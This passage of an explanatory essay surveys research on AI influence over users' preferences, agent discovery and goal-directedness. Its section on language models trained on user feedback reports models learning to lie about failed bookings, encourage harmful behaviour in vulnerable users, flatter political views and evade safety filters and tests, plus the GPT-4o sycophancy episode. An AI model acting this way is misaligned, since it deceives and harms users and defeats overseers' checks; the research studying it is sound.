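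*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers a more selective rule. The designers mark some part of the world as delicate, and the agent's objective leaves out whatever it would gain by changing that part. In a simple simulated environment, the agent passed up chances to change the delicate state but still responded when something else changed it. In a simulation of content recommendation, the method removed the incentive to manipulate users' preferences, but the experiment also showed that this doesn't guarantee safety in an unstable environment. The designers also have to know what to mark. If they mark the typist's opinions as delicate but not her predictive-text software, the AI can still gain by moving "yes" to the top of its suggestions.

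## People who change under the AI's influence

An AI may change a person's opinions over months of working with her, even if it has no motive to do so. What she wants now can then conflict with what she wanted last year. Designers therefore have to set the boundary around a person in time as well as in space, by deciding which stage of her life the AI should serve.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have brought about this change by soothing her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement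 to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward function as fixed. Carroll and colleagues include it among the things that the AI's actions can change. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has five components:

- *S*, the possible states of the world outside the person;
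- Θ, the states of mind she could be in, each written θ;
- *A*, the actions open to the AI;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability of each next state of the world and of her mind, given the present ones and the AI's action;
- *R*_θ, a separate reward function for each θ.

A person's state of mind includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences, because all of them affect how she rates events. The model can represent how a person in one state of mind rates events that happen while she is in another. For example, Alice can in January give a low rating to eating a burger in June, even if she expects to enjoy it then.

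If some policy is best under every reward function a person could come to have, the AI can follow it and nobody has to choose which version of her to serve. Carroll and colleagues call every other case normatively ambiguous. In those cases the designers need a utility function over whole histories, which settles which version's rating counts at each step. The most natural way to add θ, her state of mind, to the ordinary state and use one reward function that depends on it already takes a side on this contested question, because it rates each step by her state of mind at that step.

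The model also depends on the boundary in space, because someone must decide whether things like Otto's notebook belong to θ or to *s*. The same question arises for hunger. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want a second one, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in her reward function. A learning method that doesn't model hunger will still record it as a change in her reward function.

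### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn him into a believer. If the AI then does nothing for one step, he goes back to his old self. The two versions of Bob rate the AI's actions as follows.

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's old self | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

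Suppose the AI plans three steps ahead and adds up the ratings that Bob gives at the time. If it shows him theories at every step, he rates the first step at −100, before he believes them, and the next two at 100 each, once he does. The total is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI would leave him alone. Over *H* steps, showing him theories totals 100*H* − 200 and leaving him alone totals 10*H*, so the AI would convert Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

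The result is worse if Bob's final self rates the whole history. Three steps of conspiracy theories then score 300, and converting him scores higher than not converting him even over a single step, by 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. People judge a reply after reading it, so a reply can get a higher rating by flattering or misleading them.

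They compare eight objectives in all. The third column gives the best policy over three steps when Bob starts as his old self.

| Objective | Whose rating counts | What the AI does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Earlier selves have no say at all |
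| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | The AI can't help him become better than that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his reward function develops | Leaves him alone | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
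| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | It can favour clickbait and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers pick | Depends on their pick | Somebody has to justify the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Leaves him alone | Often only inaction is acceptable |

ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, allows only policies that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction. Among these, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Showing Bob any conspiracy theory lowers the total his old self would give, so ParetoUD allows only inaction, even though the Bob who believes the theories rates three steps of inaction at −300. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be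 practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

If the AI planned only two steps ahead, it would leave Bob alone, but short horizons can cause other problems. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons. In another of their examples, influence is worthwhile for the AI only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, where the switch from one to the other is predictable and permanent. If the average real-time reward is higher after the switch than any policy could achieve without it, the switch is always worthwhile for an AI that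 plans far enough ahead.

A defender of real-time reward could accept that the AI should convert Bob, because if the ratings are accurate, the believer's pleasure outweighs the old self's distaste. This assumes that ratings from different selves share a scale and that it makes sense to add them. Bob's old self could also protect himself by exaggerating. If he rated the first step at −1,000, conversion would give a higher total reward only over 13 or more steps. But the believer could exaggerate too, and the model sets no limit on how far either can go.

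The ratings also don't show which self deserves protection. Diana is tired and on her couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, but many people who would protect Bob from the AI would want it to nudge Diana. An objective that uses only these ratings must treat the two cases the same way.

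Carroll and colleagues concede that a fuller model might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Theirs doesn't let people directly rate a change in their own reward function, though Diana may want to become more energetic and Bob may dread becoming a believer. Including such ratings would help, but an AI that can change what people want may also change which changes they approve of.

### Leaving the person out of the calculation

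The designers could avoid ranking Bob's selves by giving the AI no incentive to choose between them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* takes this approach to what it calls delicate parts of the world, such as political beliefs, where it is hard to specify a good reward and deliberate interference can easily do harm.

An ordinary agent scores an action *a* by U(*a*, *Z*_a), the return it expects when the delicate state *Z* develops as it would after *a*. A path-specific objective replaces this with U(*a*, *Z*_ā), where *Z*_ā is how the delicate state would have developed after a default action *ā*. The score still includes any effects of *a* that don't pass through *Z*. If Bob's reward function is the delicate state and the default leaves him as he was, each conspiracy theory the AI shows him counts as −100, so the AI has no incentive to convert him.

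The paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1, while a short path would give 10 but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay where he is, so it goes the long way. If he ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because its calculation starts from where he actually is.

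The paper's simulated news recommender showed ten types of article to ten types of reader. Readers who clicked became more loyal to the service, and all readers became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

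The method therefore needs the delicate state to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. It suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. But it also considers a reader who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. A recommender could radicalise him just by recommending what interests him.

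Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an AI influences a person if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing, whatever the AI's incentives. By this definition, the news recommender can influence people even with a path-specific objective.

Designers also need a causal model of how the AI's actions affect the person. Experiments alone can't supply the path-specific effects more than one step ahead, but an accurate simulation can. They must also choose a default for the delicate state, which again means choosing which of the person's selves rates the future. They can freeze the state at its present value, so that her present self does the rating, or forecast how she would develop under some trusted policy, so that the rating comes from a self who may never exist.

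### The case for a past self

The strongest reason to serve the typist's past self is that nothing the AI does now can change what she wanted then. An AI that will serve whatever she wants next year has a riggable goal, just like the AI that chose whom to ask about the garden. If the AI instead serves the typist as she was on the day it started work, it can't raise its score by making her easier to please. Kosoy's proposal relies on the past user for similar protection.

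This protects a person only if her past self is worth protecting. Suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when he starts using the AI. His initial reward function favours them, so the AI shows him more. If he somehow recovers, the AI converts him again, although by then he rates this at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI on Bob's latest wishes might not help, because a believer will probably ask for more of the same. Few people will be free of earlier influence when they first use an AI, and some will already have had years of personalised recommendations.

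Lock-in can do harm even when no conspiracy theory is involved. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants at the start and then serves those wishes. If Charlie begins by endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will encourage it, even if he would soon have begun to question it. Similarly, the typist may at first want curt answers because she is new to the job and afraid of wasting time, and her assistant may still be giving them ten years later.

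An AI that serves the past self may also change the person a great deal. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to start, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one. By the standards of his initial self, the AI should get him writing and keep him at it, though he will then rate every step at −10. His feelings change because he got what he wanted, and the AI doesn't need to change them to succeed. Derek's case is less damaging than Charlie's, since plenty of people knowingly accept unhappiness for an ambition, but his AI would keep pushing him after he had begged it to stop.

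To allow for growth, the natural-shifts objective has the AI serve the person the user would have become without it. That way, the AI wouldn't hold Charlie to his first wishes if he was going to outgrow them anyway. But the objective doesn't reward the AI for helping him outgrow them sooner, which is what people want from a therapist or a teacher. Nobody can observe how he would have developed without the AI, and the comparison becomes less meaningful as AI systems become part of ordinary life. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice and advise more caution where defining it is hardest.

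The balance depends a good deal on how much time has passed. If Alice asks the assistant in the afternoon to refuse her a burger that evening, and it does, she misses one burger and is protected from an assistant that has an incentive to change her mind. If she made the request ten years ago, following it binds her to the wishes of someone whose health, knowledge and tastes were different. Her past wishes are therefore a better guide over a short period than over a lifetime, provided the designers record them before the AI starts to influence her. Over a longer period, the designers also need to let her revise them in a way the AI cannot exploit.

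### Preferences that form in conversation

All eight objectives assume that the person has a definite reward function at each moment. Kanwal and Tran (2026) question this in *Constructive Alignment*, drawing on psychology, economics and sociology to argue that people often form preferences through interaction rather than having them beforehand. In one experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, though the probabilities were the same. Choosing an option can also make people value it more, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

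On this view, it may be impossible simply to record a past self, because the AI's questions can shape the answers. The typist may discover that she would like roses outside her window if the AI asks about roses, or that she minds losing the only place to park her bicycle if it asks about that. If she had no settled view of the garden beforehand, the record partly reflects the question. The vaguer her wishes were, the more this weakens the argument for serving her past self. It matters less for Bob's old self, who has a firm view of conspiracy theories.

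Kanwal and Tran also argue that a person's preferences come in layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict at any one time. Alice may want a burger and also want to be healthy on the same evening. An AI deciding which Alice to serve is therefore partly deciding which layer to serve.

They see influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They want designers to govern how an AI changes people. Their formal sketch separates the AI's actions from how it presents information and frames options, and they hold designers and institutions responsible for the presentation and framing. The AI tries to improve a person's true well-being over time, within limits on how it may change her, though it can only estimate that well-being.

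One limit is inner coherence. At each step, *D*_coh measures how much the layers of her preferences disagree about what to do, and the total over time must stay below a tolerance ε:

Σ_t γ^t *D*_coh(θ_t, *s*_t) ≤ ε

Here *s*_t is the present situation, including her beliefs, and γ can make distant conflicts count for less. The limit is meant to stop an AI from feeding a craving at the expense of a person's deeper commitments. But on its own, it also permits what Alice's assistant did. When the assistant soothes her health worries, her wish for a burger no longer conflicts with anything, and *D*_coh falls. Kanwal and Tran say that practical choices should support deeper commitments, but the formula measures only disagreement and doesn't specify which layer should give way.

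Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back from her final state of mind, would not seriously regret what happened. This would rule out many choices that please her briefly and upset her afterwards. It would not protect Bob, because once he is a believer he approves of his conversion. Unlike the final-reward objective, the limit doesn't reward the AI for converting him, but it doesn't forbid the conversion either. Kanwal and Tran want further safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs, and those would have to protect Bob. They present their model as a starting point rather than a complete theory, which seems right, because it still needs an account of which influences are legitimate.

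### Language models trained to please

Carroll and colleagues work with invented people whose reward functions they know. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns when its training rewards users' approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

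In each round of training, the model talked with simulated users, starting from one of about 128,000 situations that another language model had written. The users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the model on both, and started the next round with the updated model.

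| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
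| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore made only some users vulnerable, by giving them profiles that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. With just 2% of users vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to answer the rest appropriately, so an average over all users would hide almost all of the harm. The model learned to do this even when the profiles didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

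Two safeguards did not work well. First, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, although its scores on public safety tests improved. Second, they used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught much of the bad behaviour in the training data, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about tickets but learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

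Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and they showed no difference when 2% of users were vulnerable. Written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers had a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

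Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what a person values. Their models mostly exploited users' existing weaknesses. They encouraged a man who already wanted to drink, and a woman who couldn't see the booking tool fail believed she had a ticket. This is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit its input channel, but much weaker evidence that it can turn someone into a different person, as happened to Bob.

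Simulated users also cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that other details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that reliably put the user in a better mood. The conversations lasted only one or two turns; when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. So the experiment couldn't test slow changes in what someone wants, and the conversations ended before a simulated user could regret taking the advice. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

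Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the update's changes was an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

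The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The episode fits what Williams and colleagues found, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also lasted only a few days, which is too short to show whether months of such replies would have changed what people wanted.

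## Finding agents by how they respond to interventions

The remedies for steering and for changing preferences start from a model in which somebody has already marked which variables belong to the person. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to replace that step with experiments. They say that modellers often assume a causal model with little justification, and that mistakes in the model lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

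A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly may block the water completely, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. To discover this, someone has to change the pipe or work out what would happen if it changed, because watching the rock is not enough.

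### A mouse on ice

A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph can be used to predict the results of interventions, in which someone changes part of the system from outside. A hard intervention sets a variable to one value regardless of its usual causes, while a soft intervention changes how the variable depends on those causes. Causal influence diagrams add labels for decisions and utilities, and Kenton and colleagues want to discover these labels.

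In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) is the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary graph is D → X → U.

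Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. But a clockwork mouse that can only turn right does too. To tell them apart, the experimenters change the ice and the cheese.

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
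| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A real mouse with time to learn makes the better choice in every row, while the clockwork mouse turns right throughout.

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes with mechanism variables. Each ordinary variable V has one mechanism variable, Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on its causes. X̃ contains the slipperiness *p*, Ũ contains the cheese's whereabouts *q*, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Moving the cheese doesn't make the ice more slippery, so there is no arrow between Ũ and X̃. But the mouse's decision rule changes when either *p* or *q* changes, which gives the arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. These run in the opposite direction to the ordinary arrows, from the consequences of a choice to the rule for making it.

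The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for example by being put on the ice repeatedly. A mechanism intervention changes the ice or the cheese in every round, and the experimenters measure the mouse's rule once that rule has settled. If they pick up the mouse and move it in a single later round, they have intervened on X but not on X̃, and the mouse has no chance to adapt.

### From experiments to labels

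The procedure turns a list of variables and the results of intervening on them into a labelled diagram. The first three steps make up one algorithm, and the last step is a second algorithm.

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary one of the two. If the other's distribution changes, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every ordered pair, including pairs of mechanism variables. The mouse example has six variables and so 30 pairs.
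2. For each arrow W̃ → Ṽ, make everything that W directly affects ignore W. If Ṽ still responds to W̃, then W may matter for its own sake.
3. For the arrows that remain, make everything that V directly affects ignore V. If Ṽ now stops responding to W̃, it was responding because of V's effects, and the arrow counts as "terminal".
4. Label V a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and label W a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that are connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

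The arrow Ũ → D̃ passes both tests. U affects nothing else, so step 2 has nothing to cut and the mouse still follows the cheese. If the experimenters carry the mouse to the same square whatever it chooses, its decision rule stops responding to where the cheese is, as the other test requires. The arrow X̃ → D̃ fails step 2, because once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about ice. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility, and X is only a means.

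Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent makes the best choice available, given what the others do.
- An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
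- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows coming in.
- The experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The procedure can find a decision under weaker conditions, but it may also find false decisions. The model must include something that the decision affects and that the agent cares about enough to change its behaviour, and the agent must be able to learn when that thing changes.

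These assumptions are hard to meet outside a simulation. People don't always make the best choice, and an AI that kept rewiring a typist's keyboard to learn whether she was an agent would disrupt her work. It would have to run most of these experiments inside its own model of the room, so its conclusions would depend on how accurate that model was.

### Incentives that a diagram can hide

The procedure can also correct diagrams drawn by intuition. One of these describes the website that predicts a reader's clicks as if her opinions stayed the same. The website's utility is the predicted clicks. In the diagram, its choice of post affects her later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks. *Agent Incentives* therefore concluded that the website had no incentive to control her opinions.

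Kenton and colleagues ask where the prediction comes from. Suppose engineers fitted it to past clicks, and mild readers who saw angry posts grew angrier and clicked on many more of them. The prediction for a mild reader will then favour angry posts. If angry posts stopped changing people's opinions and the engineers refitted the prediction to new data, the predicted clicks for angry posts would fall and the website would choose other posts. The website's policy therefore depends on how posts change readers, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it influences readers in a goal-directed way.

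Kenton and colleagues think *Agent Incentives* was about a different kind of prediction, which engineers obtain differently. But both versions have the same ordinary diagram, and the difference appears only when the mechanism variables are drawn. They conclude that an incentive analysis of an ordinary diagram is reliable only if no mechanisms other than the decision rules depend on one another. Armstrong and Gorman's video game, which kept pushing maces after its repair, had also learned its predictions from players it had already influenced.

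In another case, a diagram's boundary around the agent was too tight. Some learning systems have a critic that forecasts the reward of each action and an actor that follows the critic's advice. If a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the system appears not to be trying to influence the world, because the critic's only objective is accurate forecasts. The procedure finds that the actor and critic are both agents, with different utilities, and that together they do steer the world towards reward.

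### The typist and her keyboard

In the typist's room, let D be the key she presses, L the word the keyboard sends and T the drink the kitchen brings. She wants tea, and the left-hand key orders it. If a technician swaps the wiring, she gets coffee once or twice and then starts pressing the right-hand key, so her rule for choosing a key has responded to the change in wiring.

Now suppose the kitchen starts bringing coffee to anyone who orders tea, and tea to anyone who orders coffee. She switches keys again, but the keyboard still sends the same word for each key as before. If the kitchen then brings drinks at random, she no longer has a reason to care about the wiring, so it mattered to her only as a means of getting the drink she wanted. The procedure labels her keypress a decision, the drink a utility, and the keyboard's word neither.

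The procedure can exclude the keyboard from the typist without having that boundary specified in advance. The same test can also separate her deliberate muscle movements from involuntary ones, which a boundary at the muscles couldn't do. If the typist started losing her tea because of doubled letters, she would type more carefully, but a cramp would still make her double them.

She might also fail the test. Suppose she has pressed the left key every morning for twenty years, and after the swap she keeps pressing it and drinks coffee she doesn't want. Her rule for choosing a key hasn't changed, so the procedure classifies her keypress the same way it classifies the keyboard. This false negative arises because the procedure assumes that agents always make the best choice, and she doesn't. If she complains to the kitchen, a model that includes her complaints could still detect her as an agent.

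If she never learns of the swap, perhaps because the kitchen leaves the drinks on a shelf where she never sees whose is whose, her behaviour is no evidence either way about whether she is an agent. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell people about a change in plain language. This helps, but an AI must still know whether she received the message. For that, it needs to know what she observes, which is half of what a boundary is supposed to specify.

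### What made the thermostat

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The same applies to most policies produced by reinforcement learning, because the finished policy is fixed but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

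Including the creation process solves the problem of the typist's habit, because she would have formed a different habit if the right key had brought tea twenty years ago. But it also makes the keyboard count as part of an agent, because its makers would have wired it differently for kitchens that used other words. To credit the typist with her habit and still exclude the keyboard, the AI has to include decades of her past but test the keyboard only as it is today, and the definition doesn't require it to treat them differently.

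Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This suits someone who wants to know what a trained AI will pursue, but it is less suitable for a value learner. When learning a typist's values, for example, the value learner could also detect the goals of the companies that supplied the equipment on her desk.

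Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on how the system was created. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. They ask whether each of a machine's internal states can stand for a set of beliefs. The beliefs must change by Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and the machine's outputs must be the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs need only be consistent, so the typist's ignorance of the swap wouldn't disqualify her. However, the definition requires exact Bayesian updating, which people don't do, and Biehl and Virgo take the machine's inputs and outputs as given.

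Kenton and colleagues' procedure also needs a list of variables in advance, with a way to measure and change each one. If the AI's list leaves out the typist's keypress and contains only the logged word and the drink, the logged word will respond to changes in the kitchen, because her typing still determines it. The procedure then labels the logged word as the decision, which puts the boundary back at the log. The labels therefore depend on which variables are listed, and the procedure doesn't choose those.

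### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise the procedure on further grounds in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The procedure doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. If the modeller includes the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse can see, the procedure no longer finds an agent, even though the model is essentially the same. The procedure also returns only a yes or a no, and so far it is a theoretical tool.

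They propose a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares how well someone can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given utility function with how well they could do by guessing at random. The prediction comes from a family of policies π_β that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β rises the best action becomes more and more likely. For a single decision with *n* options, the score of a policy π is

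MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(D | what the system observes) − log(1/*n*) ].

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. It would score 0.69 if it always went towards the cheese or always ran away, because either pattern is unlikely to be accidental. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for anything it can't influence.

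A typist who orders the drink she prefers 88% of the time scores 0.33 when measured at the key she means to press. If the keyboard swaps 20% of her orders, the score measured at the log is 0.11, and if it swaps 60%, the score is 0.01. A drop this sharp could help an AI notice that something between the typist and the log doesn't share her aim. But a broken keyboard that always sends "tea" would score 0.69 for wanting tea, about twice the typist's score. As with the rock in the pipe, the utility function predicts the keyboard's behaviour perfectly, but nobody has tested what it would do if the kitchen changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system was observed, and suggest that applying it to interventions might fix this.

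When the utility function is unknown, researchers can apply the measure by searching for the function that best predicts behavior. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues raised the share of steps on which a policy acted at random from 10% to 90%. The policy's highest score under any utility function they found fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

One of their theorems is relevant to distinguishing a person from the record of her. If a decision can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for pursuing that variable as for pursuing the target. The kitchen sees only the log, so the typist will score at least as high for pursuing "tea" in the log as for pursuing tea. Interventions can separate the two goals, because if the kitchen swaps which drink it serves for each word, she will order "coffee" to get her tea.

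A person's responses to interventions may also reveal what she believes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An observer who knew the agent's choices under all those changes could reconstruct the model, with an error that shrinks as the choices approach the best possible. However, an AI would need to know the agent's utility function beforehand, which is what a value learner is trying to find out. The proof also covers only tasks where the decision doesn't change the environment, such as classifying images, so it doesn't apply to ordering tea. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses responses to interventions to define which outcomes an agent intends.

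In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had to find its way to a goal square on grids written as text. The model fetched the key in every trial when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17% of trials after the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, this suggests that the key was mostly a means of reaching the goal, though not entirely, because 75% of the model's mistaken moves on the grids without a door went towards the key. The model adapted without retraining because the new layout was in its prompt, so a system with frozen weights may still be able to adapt.

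Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. Larger grids and more walls made it less accurate, but behaviour alone can't show whether such failures come from a lack of skill or of purpose. Arghal and colleagues therefore also decoded the model's internal activations. They found a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. A similar look inside a typist would show whether she had heard about the new wiring. The evidence so far comes from one fairly small model on simple grids that it could see in full.

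### Several agents in one room

The typist's keyboard might have an autocomplete program that continually learns which suggestions she accepts. If the kitchen swaps the meanings of "tea" and "coffee", she begins to reject "tea", and the program eventually suggests "coffee". If the program's designers made it respond as though she accepted every suggestion, it would have nothing to adapt to. When the analysis includes its learning, the autocomplete is an agent whose utility is her acceptance of its suggestions, while the typist's utility is the drink she gets. The procedure can distinguish the two agents because their utilities differ.

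If the designers instead trained the autocomplete to get her the drink she likes, it would share her utility, and the procedure would merge the two into one agent. This happened when Kenton and colleagues applied the procedure to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human and the robot receive the same reward. The procedure drew the right arrows between the mechanisms but assigned both players' decisions to a single agent. This is awkward for value learning, because an AI that served the typist perfectly would be the hardest to tell apart from her. Kenton and colleagues hope that a better rule for grouping decisions will solve the problem.

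The procedure can also miss a person who only gives feedback. Suppose the typist rates each reply after she reads it. Her rating affects the AI's reward, but it can't improve a reply she has already read. The procedure holds the AI's rule fixed while it tests hers, so her rating changes nothing she cares about and doesn't count as a decision. Kenton and colleagues describe this failure for two abstract agents, one of which can help itself only by changing how the other behaves. If the model includes the AI's next reply, and that reply depends on her rating, the procedure can find her.

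If these faults were repaired, the method would give a value learner a test for agency that doesn't rely on a fixed port, and a way to separate what an agent wants from its means of getting it. But it would identify every agent in the model, and it has no rule for choosing whose utility the AI should serve. The colleague who reads the logs would pass the test as easily as the typist, because if someone moved the logs to another folder, he would look for them there.

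## Whether the boundary is a fact or a choice

Kenton and colleagues' procedure puts the typist's boundary in different places depending on which variables a modeller has listed. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every test for agency depends on an observer's choices in this way. On their view, whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments that an observer makes before examining the system. If they are right, an AI can't find out where a person ends the way it can measure her height, because someone has to choose a frame first.

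### Four conditions and four choices

The argument has three steps.

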